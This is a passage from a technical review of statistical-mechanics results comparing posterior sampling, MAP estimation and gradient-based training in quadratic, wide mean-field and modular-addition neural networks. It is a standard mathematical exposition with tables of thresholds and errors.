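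Volume has a similar effect in narrow networks, where $m<d$. The nonzero eigenvalues of $S$ are those of an $m\times m$ matrix whose density contains its determinant raised to the power $(d-m-1)/2$, so samples have rank $m$ even when a lower rank would fit the data.

The MAP estimate here also depends on the choice of coordinates. Maximising the density of $S$ instead of $W$ adds $-\frac{m-d-1}{2}\log\det S$ to the penalty, so the two penalties agree only when $m=d+1$. Without data, MAP over $W$ gives $S=0$, while MAP over $S$ gives $(1-\frac{d+1}{m})I$, which is about half the identity for $m=2d$. The prior mean is $I$.

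### Message passing and state evolution

Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, derived the Bayes-optimal error with the replica method and built an algorithm, GAMP-RIE, that reaches it. It is a matrix version of the approximate message passing in the previous section. From its current estimate $\hat S$ the algorithm computes residuals $r_i$, the gaps between observed and predicted outputs, corrected for echoes of earlier estimates. It then forms

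$$\mathcal R = \hat S + \frac{1}{2\alpha d}\sum_{i=1}^n r_iZ_i .$$

On average $\mathcal R$ equals $S^*$, and its random error behaves like $\sqrt\xi\,G$, where $G$ is a symmetric matrix of Gaussian entries with variance $1/d$. The eigenvalues of $G$ follow a semicircle distribution between $-2$ and 2. This noise pushes the eigenvalues of $\mathcal R$ apart. The next step applies the shrinkage that gives the lowest average squared error. It keeps the eigenvectors of $\mathcal R$ and replaces each eigenvalue $\ell$ by $\ell-2\xi h(\ell)$, where $h(\ell)$ is the average of $1/(\ell-t)$ over the eigenvalues $t$ of $\mathcal R$.

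Better estimates leave smaller residuals and therefore less noise. If $\epsilon = |\hat S-S^*|^2/d$ is the current error and the labels have no noise of their own, then $\xi = \epsilon/2\alpha$. One number per step thus describes the whole algorithm:

$$\epsilon_{t+1} = F\Big(\frac{\epsilon_t}{2\alpha}\Big),$$

where $F(\xi)$ is the error of the best denoiser at noise variance $\xi$. This recursion is called state evolution. In every case that Maillard and colleagues examined, it had a single fixed point, at the Bayes-optimal error. The algorithm therefore has no counterpart here to the range of signal strengths where it failed in the matrix-tensor model. Runs with 100 and 200 inputs and half as many hidden units agreed closely with the theory.

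The original derivation replaced each $Z_i$ by a Gaussian matrix with the same mean and covariance. *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing* (Xu, Maillard and colleagues, 2025) proved that this replacement is valid and that the formula for the error is correct. The proof covers noisy labels and every fixed width ratio except exactly 1.

Penalised training also amounts to denoising a noisy matrix, but with a different denoiser. Erba and colleagues studied the minimiser of the squared error plus weight decay for students with $m\ge d$. At the solution, the student's matrix behaves like $S^*+\sqrt\xi\,G$ after subtracting the same amount $q$ from every eigenvalue and setting negative results to zero. They proved the resulting error formula with message passing, using the problem's convexity in $S$. The loss has no bad local minima at these widths, so gradient descent reaches the minimiser. Runs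 with 300 inputs matched the formula.

For narrower students, the rank limit makes the problem non-convex. Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, followed gradient flow with dynamical mean-field theory. They obtained the same denoiser, except that the student keeps only the $m$ largest eigenvalues. For their long-time equations, they assumed without proof that the influence of early training steps eventually fades. Simulations with 100 inputs agreed very well with the equations whenever there was some weight decay.

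### Perfect recovery at teacher width $0.2d$

Given enough data with noiseless labels, each learner recovers $S^*$ exactly. State evolution gives the threshold. At low noise, the denoiser's error is about $c\,\xi$ for some constant $c$, so each step multiplies the error by $c/(2\alpha)$, and the error goes to zero if $\alpha > c/2$.

The best denoiser that knows the teacher's width removes all noise except the part that could pass for a change in a matrix of rank $m$. This gives $c = 2\kappa-\kappa^2$ and a threshold of

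$$\alpha = \kappa - \frac{\kappa^2}{2}\qquad(\kappa\le1),$$

or 0.18 at $\kappa=0.2$. The same number follows from counting parameters: with 1,000 inputs and 200 hidden units, $S^*$ has about 180,000 degrees of freedom, and the posterior average needs about 180,000 examples.

A student with at least 1,000 hidden units and vanishing weight decay needs about 256,000 examples to recover $S^*$. To remove the noise eigenvalues, it has to subtract an amount proportional to $\sqrt\xi$ from the real eigenvalues too, and this extra error raises $c$ from 0.36 to 0.51. Without weight decay, nothing favors $S^*$ over the other matrices that fit the data, so a wide student needs 340,000 examples, the point at which $S^*$ becomes the only fit. That is still fewer than the 500,500 free entries of $S$, because $S^*$ has 800 zero eigenvalues and any change that would make one of them negative is ruled out.

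Solving the formulas of Martin and colleagues for a teacher of width $0.2d$ gives these sample ratios $n/d^2$:

| Student width | Recovery with vanishing weight decay | Recovery without weight decay | Fit becomes unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2d$ | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| $0.3d$ | 0.247 | 0.255 | 0.280 |
| $0.4d$ | 0.255 | 0.320 | 0.323 |
| $0.6d$ or more | 0.256 | 0.340 | 0.340 |

The column for training without weight decay is a conjecture based on many simulations. For students narrower than $d$, it is also a conjecture from simulations that the last column marks where the fit becomes unique. For wide students, Erba and colleagues independently derived the values 0.256 and 0.34, and rejected an earlier conjecture that would have put the last entry at 0.18. A wide network can fit even random labels up to $\alpha = 0.25$, so the fit cannot be unique below that value.

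When the student has the teacher's width, MAP needs no more data than the posterior average. If the student is too wide, its prior is wrong, and MAP has an advantage over sampling. A posterior sample from a network with $m>d+1$ is a random fit weighted by the Wishart density, which is zero at any low-rank matrix such as $S^*$. Sampling therefore cannot recover $S^*$ until the fit is unique, at 0.34, whereas MAP recovers it at 0.256. As with the LASSO, a prior that describes the signal badly can still give a useful penalty.

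### Errors before recovery

Two estimators can have the same threshold but different errors below it. We can compare the errors explicitly when the teacher's width is much smaller than the input dimension. In this regime, the nonzero eigenvalues of $S^*$ are nearly equal, and we can rescale them to 1. Let $a = n/(md)$ be the number of examples per teacher weight, and let $e$ be the error relative to that of the prior mean. In these units, the noise variance is $\xi = e/2a$.

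Noise with $\xi<1$ moves each of these eigenvalues to $1+\xi$ and tilts its eigenvector, whose squared overlap with the true direction becomes $1-\xi$. The best response is to return the eigenvalue $1-\xi$, which leaves an error of $2\xi-\xi^2$. Setting this equal to $2a\xi$ gives

$$e = 4a(1-a)\qquad\text{for } \tfrac12\le a\le1,$$

as Maillard and colleagues found. Below $a=\frac12$ the noise hides the signal completely and the error is 1.

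A wide student with weight decay has to subtract at least $2\sqrt\xi$, the edge of the noise spectrum. It returns $(1-\sqrt\xi)^2$, which is too small, and its error is $6\xi-8\xi^{3/2}+3\xi^2$. With vanishing weight decay this leads to the formula of Erba and colleagues,

$$e = \tfrac29\,a\,\big(4-\sqrt{6a-2}\big)^2\qquad\text{for }\tfrac12\le a\le3 .$$

The wide student therefore needs three examples per teacher weight for perfect recovery, compared with one for the posterior average.

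If the student has exactly the teacher's width, the equations of Martin and colleagues reduce in the same limit to $e = 2/(2-a)$ for $a<1$, and $e$ drops suddenly to zero at $a=1$.

| Examples per teacher weight $a$ | Posterior mean | Posterior sample | Smallest-norm fit, teacher's width | Smallest-norm fit, wide student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.60 | 0.98 |
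| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 1.82 | 0.93 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the teacher's width, the MAP estimate's error grows with more data until it drops abruptly to zero. For $a<1$, a narrow network can fit every label with a matrix unrelated to $S^*$, and some of these fits have a smaller norm than the teacher. Their squared norm is $\sqrt{a/(2-a)}$ times the teacher's. At $a=0.9$ this factor is 90%, which lowers the penalty by about 950 nats for a network with 1,000 inputs and 20 hidden units, so the MAP estimate is such a fit. Weight settings near the teacher's norm occupy far more volume, and a posterior sample, which has the same distribution as the teacher, lies among them. The sample's error falls below that of the MAP estimate of the same width at $a\approx0.73$.

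A wide student avoids this extreme failure because it can spread its fit over many small eigenvalues. But between $a=0.86$ and $a=3$, its error is higher than that of a posterior sample from the correctly sized network.

### Gradient descent that behaves like a sampler

In linear models, plain gradient descent started from a random draw of the prior samples from the posterior, and Maillard and colleagues observed nearly the same behavior here. They trained students of the teacher's width, $d/2$, on noiseless labels without weight decay, starting from weights drawn from the prior. With 100 and 200 inputs, the error of a single run was almost exactly twice the Bayes-optimal error, as it is for a posterior sample. Averaging the predictions of 64 runs reduced the error to the Bayes-optimal level.

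Their explanation is heuristic. The examples constrain $S$ only along the matrices $x_ix_i^\top$, and gradient descent leaves a random remainder in the other directions. If this remainder averages to zero over starting points, the average of the solutions is the posterior mean. They conjecture that gradient descent samples the posterior here, although the problem is non-convex.

The result depends on the distribution of the initial weights. Martin and colleagues changed the variance of these weights in runs without weight decay and got quite different errors for the same amount of data. The agreement also fails with label noise, because plain gradient descent then fits the noise. In Maillard and colleagues' noisy runs, every starting point led to the same function once $\alpha$ exceeded about 0.3, so averaging over runs changed nothing and the error stayed above the optimum.

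### Langevin dynamics between the two limits

Adding thermal noise to training connects the penalised fit to the posterior. Rescale the weights so that $S = WW^\top$, and let $\Delta$ be the variance of the label noise. With inverse temperature $\beta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, the long-run distribution of the Langevin dynamics that Martin and colleagues studied is

$$p(W)\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{\beta}{2\alpha}\sum_i\big(y_i-\mathrm{Tr}(Z_iWW^\top)\big)^2 - 2\beta d\lambda\,|W|^2\Big).$$

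This is the correct posterior for a student of the teacher's width if

$$\beta = \frac\alpha\Delta,\qquad \lambda = \frac{\kappa\Delta}{4\alpha}.$$

Martin and colleagues show in appendices that taking the temperature to zero at fixed $\lambda$ recovers their equations for gradient flow, and that a suitable finite temperature recovers Maillard and colleagues' equations for the Bayes-optimal error.

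In high dimension, the long-run distribution again looks like a denoising problem:

$$p(W)\propto\exp\Big(-r\beta d\,\big|WW^\top-S^*-\sqrt\xi\,G\big|^2-2\beta d\lambda\,|W|^2\Big),$$

where $r$ depends on how much $WW^\top$ fluctuates. The noise variance $\xi$ is $1/2\alpha$ times the sum of $\Delta/2$ and the error of the average of $WW^\top$. At zero temperature this energy has no local minima other than global ones. Martin and colleagues take this as evidence that gradient flow finds the global minimum even for narrow students.

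The derivation assumes that the learner's statistics stop changing with time and that its response to small perturbations matches its spontaneous fluctuations. The trapped sampler in the matrix-tensor model violated the second condition over long intervals. For quadratic networks, simulations of gradient flow showed no sign of this trapping, but nobody has proved that the Langevin sampler avoids it.

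### Label noise and the remaining constant factor

When labels are noisy, a wide student with very little weight decay fits the noise as well as the signal. As the sample size grows, its test error peaks near the largest size at which it can still fit every label, then declines. Erba and colleagues found that the peak sharpens as the weight decay shrinks. The peak's location also depends on the data. For a teacher of width $0.2d$, the limit for exact fitting is close to 0.34 when the label noise is very weak, and it falls towards 0.25 as noise dominates. Stronger weight decay reduces the peak, so a fair comparison with the posterior average requires tuning the weight decay.

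Girardin, Troiani and colleagues (2026), in *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks*, made that comparison for teachers whose eigenvalues decay as a power law, $i^{-\gamma}$ with $\gamma>\frac12$. With $n$ examples, roughly the first $(n/d)^{1/2\gamma}$ directions stand out from the noise. Each one that the student learns adds an error of order $d/n$, so the total scales as

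$$\Big(\frac nd\Big)^{-(1-\frac1{2\gamma})}$$

for $n$ between $d$ and $d^{1+2\gamma}$. This is the Bayes-optimal rate. Well-tuned weight decay reaches it if the student is wide enough. So does a well-chosen width with weak weight decay, or training at full width and then discarding all but the strongest directions. At $\gamma=1.25$, ten times as much data reduces the error about fourfold. Simulations with 400 inputs agreed with the predicted errors, though the derivation extends message-passing formulas beyond the range where anyone has proved them.

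The penalised fit can match the posterior mean's rate and still have a larger error by a constant factor, which is three in the narrow-teacher limit. As $a$ grows, the posterior mean's error approaches $\Delta/2a$, while Erba and colleagues obtain $3\Delta/2a$ for a wide student at every fixed strength of weight decay. The difference comes from the denoisers. At low noise the posterior mean has error $2\xi$, while the penalised fit has error $6\xi$ because it subtracts $2\sqrt\xi$ from each signal eigenvalue, which adds $(2\sqrt\xi)^2 = 4\xi$. Increasing the weight decay only makes it subtract more.

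Limiting the student's width to the teacher's removes this penalty. Truncation discards the noise eigenvalues without shrinking the others, and with vanishing weight decay the error is $2\xi+3\xi^2$, so the leading constant is optimal again. This works because the right width is known in advance and the signal eigenvalues are well separated from the noise, whereas a power-law spectrum has no such gap.

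### Other activations and the specialisation transition

With a quadratic activation, the output depends on the hidden units' weights only through $S$, which does not identify the individual units. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) uses the replica method to study general activations with the same scaling of width and data. If the activation has Hermite components of order three or higher, the output depends on more than $S$. A student can then align its individual hidden units with the teacher's, which Barbier and colleagues call specialisation.

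With little data, the posterior stays on the "universal" solution. The student learns combinations of the teacher's weights, but hardly any of its units align with individual teacher units, and its error is the same whether the teacher's weights are binary or Gaussian. Above a critical $n/d^2$, specialised networks dominate the posterior and have a lower error. If all output weights are equal, almost all units specialise at once. If they differ, the units with the largest output weights specialise first because they influence the labels most. For Gaussian weights, the transition requires an activation with terms beyond quadratic.

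The relation between the error of one sampled network and the optimal error holds for any activation, since it requires only that the prior and noise level be correct. If $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the Bayes-optimal error on noisy test labels, a single posterior sample has error $2\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}-\Delta$. If the average error of sampled networks stays above this value, the sampler has not reached the posterior.

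Practical samplers often fail this kind of check. For teachers with binary weights, Barbier and colleagues found that Metropolis-Hastings sampling, which accepts or rejects random changes, got stuck in a disordered state with a higher error. For Gaussian weights, they tested Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that uses gradients, and ADAM, a standard optimiser. Both could find the specialised solution for some targets, but the time they needed grew exponentially with $d$. The evidence of hardness was inconclusive for some distributions of the output weights. A version of GAMP-RIE for general activations matches the error of the universal solution at every sample size and by construction never specialises. It is still unknown whether any polynomial-time method can do better on the hard targets.

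A formula from Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, suggests why a random start leads to the worse solution. It applies to activations without a second-order Hermite component. The overlap $q$ between a student unit and its teacher unit maximises

$$s\,g(q) + q + \log(1-q),\qquad s = \frac nd\cdot\frac{v^2}{\Delta+\varepsilon},$$

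where $v$ is the unit's output weight, $\varepsilon$ the Bayes-optimal error on noiseless outputs, and $g(q)$ the average product of two activations whose inputs have correlation $q$. The last two terms are the entropy cost of alignment, the same expression as in the matrix-tensor model. For a purely cubic Hermite activation $g(q)=q^3$. The best overlap jumps from zero to about 0.64 when $s$ reaches 1.46. Near $q=0$, however, the entropy cost is about $q^2/2$, which exceeds $s\,q^3$ for small enough $q$ however large $s$ is. Zero overlap therefore remains a local maximum at every signal strength, and a learner that starts at random begins next to it.

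Nguyen and Barbier checked their predictions with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs that began with the learnable units already aligned to the teacher's. Those runs confirm which solution the posterior favours, but they do not test whether a sampler could find it. When the output weights decayed as a power law, a student trained with ADAM had a lower test error with about as many units as the data can identify than with the teacher's full width. The smaller student's error scaled with the Bayes-optimal exponents and was only slightly above the Bayes-optimal error.

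## Very wide networks: when entropy counts as much as weight size

The quadratic networks had a width proportional to their input dimension. If the width $N$ grows while the inputs and the training set stay fixed, the network's output depends only on the distribution of weights across neurons. Whether a posterior sample then agrees with the MAP estimate depends on how the output scales with $N$. Under one scaling they differ even at infinite width, but under a stronger one posterior sampling becomes MAP estimation.

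### A network as a distribution over neurons

Take a network with one hidden layer and an averaged output,

$$f(x) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N a_i\,\varphi(w_i\cdot x),$$

and give every weight a standard Gaussian prior. Write $\theta = (a,w)$ for the weights of one neuron. When $N$ is large, removing one neuron hardly changes $f$, so each neuron responds to the others only through their combined output. The posterior then looks like $N$ independent draws from a single distribution $\rho$, and the output is $f_\rho(x) = \mathbb{E}_\rho[a\,\varphi(w\cdot x)]$. Inserting such a product into the free energy $F = \mathbb{E}[E]-S$ and dividing by $N$ gives

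$$\frac FN = \bar\beta\,L(f_\rho) + \mathbb{E}_\rho\Big[\frac{|\theta|^2}{2}\Big] - S(\rho) + \text{const},\qquad \bar\beta = \frac{n\beta}{N}.$$

The three parts are the data misfit, the cost of large weights and the entropy of the neuron distribution. Without the misfit, the other two balance at the prior. With it, the minimiser is

$$\rho(\theta)\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{|\theta|^2}{2}+\frac{\bar\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-f_\rho(x_i)\big)\,a\,\varphi(w\cdot x_i)\Big).$$

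This equation has $\rho$ on both sides because the residuals determine how each neuron behaves, and the neurons together determine the residuals. Dmitry and Lauren, in *Mean field sequence*, tested this self-consistency on a small network with two inputs. They froze a trained wide network as a background and trained 2,048 new neurons against it, each independently. The new neurons had the same clover-leaf distribution of weights as the originals, and together they reached a very similar loss.

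### The scaling exponent acts as a temperature

Now replace the factor $1/N$ by $N^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma\ge\frac12$. To produce an output of order one, each neuron has to contribute $N^{\gamma-1}$ on average.

For $\gamma<1$ this contribution shrinks to zero as the network widens. Shifting the average of a random quantity by a small $\delta$ lowers its entropy relative to the prior by about $\delta^2$ nats, so the total reduction over $N$ neurons is of order $N^{2\gamma-1}$. Each neuron moves only slightly, and the hidden weights keep their prior distribution. The network then performs regression with the fixed kernel $K(x,x') = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prior}}[\varphi(w\cdot x)\,\varphi(w\cdot x')]$, which does not depend on the labels. For $\gamma$ above $\frac12$, the noise also has to fall as the width grows. Göring and colleagues show that the energy term linking the data to a single neuron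 has a factor $N^{-\gamma}$, so with fixed noise the prior dominates and the output tends to zero.

For $\gamma\ge1$ the calculation is simplest with the ReLU activation, $\varphi(z)=\max(z,0)$, because multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Substituting $a = N^{(\gamma-1)/2}\tilde a$ and $w = N^{(\gamma-1)/2}\tilde w$ turns the network back into an average, $f = \frac1N\sum\tilde a_i\varphi(\tilde w_i\cdot x)$. The weight cost gains a factor $N^{\gamma-1}$, while the entropy only changes by a constant. With $n\beta = N^\gamma\bar\beta$, dividing the free energy by $N^\gamma$ gives

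$$\frac{F}{N^\gamma} = \bar\beta\,L(f_{\tilde\rho}) + \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\rho}\Big[\frac{|\tilde\theta|^2}{2}\Big] - N^{1-\gamma}\,S(\tilde\rho)+\text{const}.$$

The factor in front of the entropy is a temperature. At $\gamma=1$ it equals 1, and all three parts are of the same order. When $\gamma>1$, the temperature falls to zero as the network widens, while the prior's penalty remains in the energy. This cools the whole posterior, so a posterior sample approaches the MAP estimate. If $\bar\beta$ is also large, that estimate is the smallest-norm fit.

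The three rows below show how much this matters for a single training example with an input of length 1 and a label of 1, using $N=10{,}000$ ReLU neurons. The values of $n\beta$ are 2, $2N$ and $2N^{1.5}$, and the predictions are for the training input itself, to leading order in $N$.

| $\gamma$ | Average contribution per neuron for a perfect fit | Cost per neuron (nats) | Temperature $N^{1-\gamma}$ | Average prediction of posterior samples | Prediction of MAP |
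|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 98 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The MAP column follows from one inequality. A neuron contributes at most $|a||w|N^{-\gamma}$ to the output and has a penalty of at least $|a||w|$, so an output $f$ requires a total penalty of at least $N^\gamma f$ nats. At $\gamma=\frac12$ this is $100f$, while a perfect fit reduces the misfit by only 1 nat, so the MAP estimate sets every weight to zero and learns nothing. In the posterior sample, neurons already have weights of ordinary size because most of the volume is there, and tilting them slightly can produce the same output. At $\gamma=1$ both learners fit the example, but entropy reduces the effective penalty on larger outputs for the sample, and the difference between 0.67 and 0.50 remains however wide the network is. The two predictions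 converge only when $\gamma>1$.

### Langevin dynamics with and without the entropy term

Shang, Wakayama and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, analyse noisy gradient descent directly on the distribution of neurons. They confine the weights to a bounded region instead of penalising their size. As training time goes to infinity, the distribution $\nu$ of neurons minimises

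$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-f_\nu(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda\int\nu\log\nu,$$

where $\lambda$ is the temperature of the injected noise.

The squared error is not convex in the weights, but it is convex in $\nu$ because the output is linear in $\nu$. For $\lambda>0$ the entropy term makes the objective strictly convex, so it has only one minimiser. At $\lambda=0$ there may be several, since many distributions of neurons can produce the same outputs on the training data. The result can then depend on the initial distribution. The limit $\gamma>1$ also removes the entropy, but the weight penalty remains and favours small-norm fits.

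Shang and colleagues prove recovery guarantees at low but positive temperature for targets that depend on the input only through a few hidden directions. Although the entropy term penalises concentrated distributions, the neurons cluster tightly around those directions at low temperature. Above a sharp transition at a temperature of order one, they spread out. With $M$ hidden directions, the squared error falls as $Md/n$ up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate. These results assume Gaussian inputs, weights on a sphere, and an activation suited to the target.

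### Reduced entropy

At $\gamma=1$ the posterior pays a fixed number of nats per neuron to fit a target. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, use this price as a measure of how complex a target is. Let $\pi_N$ be the prior over networks of width $N$ and $L(\theta)$ the average squared error over all inputs. The reduced entropy of a target $y$ at accuracy $\varepsilon$ is

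$$s_\infty(y,\varepsilon) = \limsup_{N\to\infty}\;-\frac1N\log\pi_N\big(L(\theta)\le\varepsilon\big).$$

The reduced entropy measures, per neuron, how unlikely a random network is to compute the target. If the single example in the table were the only possible input, the reduced entropy of an exact fit would be 0.52, so a random network with 1,000 neurons would produce the right answer with probability about $e^{-520}$.

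Their inputs are strings of $d$ bits, all equally likely, and their networks have a fixed number of layers and a bounded activation. The learner is a draw from a Gibbs posterior, proportional to $e^{-N\bar\beta\hat L}$ times the prior, where $\hat L$ is the training error. "Polynomial" below means bounded by a fixed power of $d$. For a family of targets, one for each $d$, the theorem states that these conditions are equivalent:

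- the infinite-width learner reaches a small error from polynomially many random examples;
- a learner of polynomial width does so;
- some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the target with a small error;
- the reduced entropy is polynomial.

A network can memorise the whole table of inputs, so every target has a reduced entropy of at most a power of $2^d$. The condition therefore separates targets with structure from those without. Kernel methods, and therefore networks with $\gamma<1$, need more than polynomially many examples to learn some targets that meet the condition, such as parities (whether the number of 1s in some subset of the bits is even or odd), which small networks can compute.

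#### From a small network to a wide one

Vaintrob and Hänni bound the reduced entropy by cloning. They start with a network that has $W$ neurons per layer and computes the target. They replace each neuron with $m$ copies, so that $N = Wm$, and divide the hidden weights by $\sqrt m$. The wide network then computes exactly the same function.

An exact copy has prior probability zero, so each copied quantity only has to match its target within a small tolerance. At most $d+W+1$ numbers per neuron need to be close to their targets: its input weights, its average connection to each group of copies, and its output weight. The other connections stay random and have little effect because they cancel when all the copies in a group agree. With 20 inputs and 50 original neurons, each neuron has 71 constrained numbers. Fixing each number to within 0.001 lowers the log prior probability by about 7 nats,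 plus half the square of its target value. The total reduction is around 500 nats per neuron, plus the extra reduction from large weights, and it does not grow with the width.

#### From a wide network to a small one

The proof of the converse keeps a random subset of the neurons. This direction is harder because training has changed the neurons' distribution. A layer's activations form the kernel $K(x,x') = \mathbb{E}[\varphi(\zeta(x))\,\varphi(\zeta(x'))]$, where $\zeta(x)$ is the input to a neuron's activation function $\varphi$. The kernel's eigenvalues add up to at most 1, so at most $1/\lambda_0$ of them are $\lambda_0$ or larger.

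In those "active" directions, the small network reproduces what the sampled neurons learned. In the others, which Vaintrob and Hänni call lazy, it replaces the learned values with fresh draws from the prior. Their key lemma shows that this replacement changes the average of any smooth function of $p$ neuron inputs by at most $p\sqrt{\lambda_0}$ times a polynomial factor. With $\lambda_0 = 0.0001$, there are at most 10,000 active directions, and the factor $\sqrt{\lambda_0}$ in the error bound is 0.01. The resulting network agrees closely with the infinite one on all $2^d$ inputs at once, and this guarantee requires only an extra factor of about $d$, the logarithm of the number of inputs.

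This agreement also explains generalisation. Networks of polynomial size with bounded weights form a small enough class that polynomially many examples suffice to estimate every member's error accurately. Since the infinite-width solution is close to a member of this class, a low training error implies a low error on new inputs. In the free energy, the data term and weight penalty shape the active directions, while entropy keeps the lazy ones random. For $\gamma>1$ the lazy part is too small to affect the output, so the small network can leave it out.

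#### What the theorem leaves open

The polynomials' exponents grow in proportion to the number of layers, so doubling the depth roughly squares the bounds. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that the constants are practical or that training finds the Gibbs posterior. They take the existence of the infinite-width limit from earlier work. For finite widths larger than polynomial, the proof would need a further assumption about how much averages over neurons fluctuate.

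They leave those widths, and the scalings above 1, to a companion paper that does not appear to be public as of early December 2026. If its result for $\gamma>1$ has the same form, smallest-norm fitting and posterior sampling would learn the same targets from polynomial data in this class of networks. Their errors at a given sample size could still differ greatly, as they do in the quadratic networks.

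#### A lower bound on the data

A similar prior probability gives a lower bound on the number of examples. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, define the alignment $A$ as the overlap between the network's output and the target, scaled so that a perfect fit has $A=1$. For noise variance $\sigma^2$, the likelihood factor in the posterior is at most 1, and its average over the prior is at least $e^{-nk/2\sigma^2}$, where $k$ is the mean squared error of a random network on the training data. A posterior sample can therefore align well with reasonable probability only if

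$$n \gtrsim \frac{2\sigma^2}{k}\,\big(-\log \Pr_{\text{prior}}[A\ge\alpha]\big),\qquad \alpha\approx1.$$

At $\gamma=1$ the log probability grows like $N$ while the noise variance has to shrink like $1/N$, so the bound stays the same at every width.

The probability can rarely be calculated exactly, so the method estimates it by comparing patterns that could produce a good alignment. The neurons of a layer may stay at the prior, keep a Gaussian distribution that is stretched along a useful feature, or include a few that specialise in that feature. The most probable combination predicts how much data the network needs and which layer learns. The method reproduces known scaling exponents, but it is a heuristic, and the bound itself becomes uninformative as the noise goes to zero.

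### Modular addition as a phase transition

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by $P$. It became a standard task for studying grokking, in which a network's test accuracy stays poor for a long time and then rises quickly. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, explain such a change as a property of the posterior, without reference to training time.

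Their network has $2P$ inputs, two of which are 1 to mark the two numbers, and $P$ outputs, one for each possible answer:

$$f_p(x) = \sum_{i=1}^N a_{pi}\,(w_i\cdot x)^2 .$$

The first-layer weights have prior variance 1, the output weights have a variance set by $\sigma_a^2$, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The training set is the entire addition table, which has $P^2$ entries.

In the infinite-width kernel limit, the network treats all $(P-1)^2$ pairs of nonzero frequencies, one from each input number, alike. For $P=401$ there are 160,000 pairs, but the answer depends only on the 400 in which the two frequencies match. Because the kernel doesn't favour those 400, it needs examples of almost the whole table, so it can only memorise.

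A network of finite width can prefer them. Let $q$ be the squared size of a neuron's component at one frequency, taken to be equal for the two numbers, and let $r$ be the fraction of the target that the network has not yet learned. The energy of a neuron at that frequency is

$$P\Big[q - u\,r^2q^2 + \frac c3\,q^3\Big],\qquad u = \frac{2\sigma_a^2P^2}{N\sigma^4}.$$

The first term penalizes large weights, and the second rewards reducing the error. Rubin and colleagues added the third, a weak extra penalty of strength $c$, to keep the calculation tractable. This penalty makes the frequencies independent, so a single neuron can carry several.

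#### Three phases

When $u$ is small, the only relevant minimum is at $q=0$. As $u$ grows, a second minimum at large $q$ deepens, and with $r=1$ the two are equally deep when $u = 2\sqrt{c/3}$. For the values that Rubin and colleagues used ($P=401$, $N=1{,}000$, $\sigma_a^2 = 2\times10^{-6}$, $c=0.0001$), this happens at $\sigma^2\approx0.236$, with the second minimum at $q\approx173$. In their numerical solution, which includes corrections for finite $P$, the transition is at $\sigma^2=0.227$.

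As some neurons acquire the frequency, the unlearned fraction $r$ falls, which reduces the reward for the rest. The two minima therefore stay equally deep over a range of noise levels, with $r=\sigma^2/0.236$, and the neurons do not all move at once. Kernel regression with the adapted neurons gives $r = \sigma^2/(\sigma^2+0.06\,p)$, where $p$ is the share of neurons that carry a given frequency. Equating the two expressions for $r$ gives $p = (0.236-\sigma^2)/0.06$.

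| Noise variance $\sigma^2$ | Share of neurons carrying a given frequency | Unlearned fraction of the target |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.236 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.206 | 50% | 0.87 |
| 0.176 | 100% | 0.75 |

The numerical solution agrees, with the mixed phase ending near 0.175 and $r$ at about 0.7. Physicists call this a first-order transition and compare the mixed phase to water droplets forming in vapour. The jump occurs in individual neurons, whose $q$ is either near 0 or near 173, while the network's average output changes continuously, with a kink at each end of the mixed phase. Within that phase the two minima differ by only about a nat, so the proportion of neurons at each also depends on its number of equivalent settings, much as volume determines how much probability each tied minimum gets in a cooled posterior.

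Noise, width and data all affect the network through $u$. Halving the noise variance multiplies $u$ by four. Doubling the width alone halves $u$, which would lower the critical noise variance from 0.236 to 0.167. If the width goes to infinity with everything else fixed, $u$ vanishes and the network stays in its memorising phase. To keep $u$ constant, the noise and the output weights must shrink as the width grows, as they do at $\gamma=1$.

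#### What the theory does not test

Rubin and colleagues solved these equations but did not train networks on modular addition. The training set is the whole addition table, so there is no test set, and in the so-called "memorising" phase the average output captures almost nothing of the target. *Mean field sequence* describes the modular theory as experimentally verified to extremely high precision, but the sampled networks in the paper all learned a different target. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) provides indirect support from ordinary training, reporting that trained two-layer networks also solve the task in terms of frequencies, by a form of majority vote.

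A noisy learner might also fail to find the second minimum. According to the energy formula, $q=0$ remains a local minimum at every noise level. The barrier between the two minima exceeds 10,000 nats at the transition and falls to a few tens of nats only when $\sigma^2$ is near 0.01. So Langevin dynamics that starts with small weights could stay in the memorising phase far below the critical noise, as it did in the matrix-tensor model.

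### What sampled networks show

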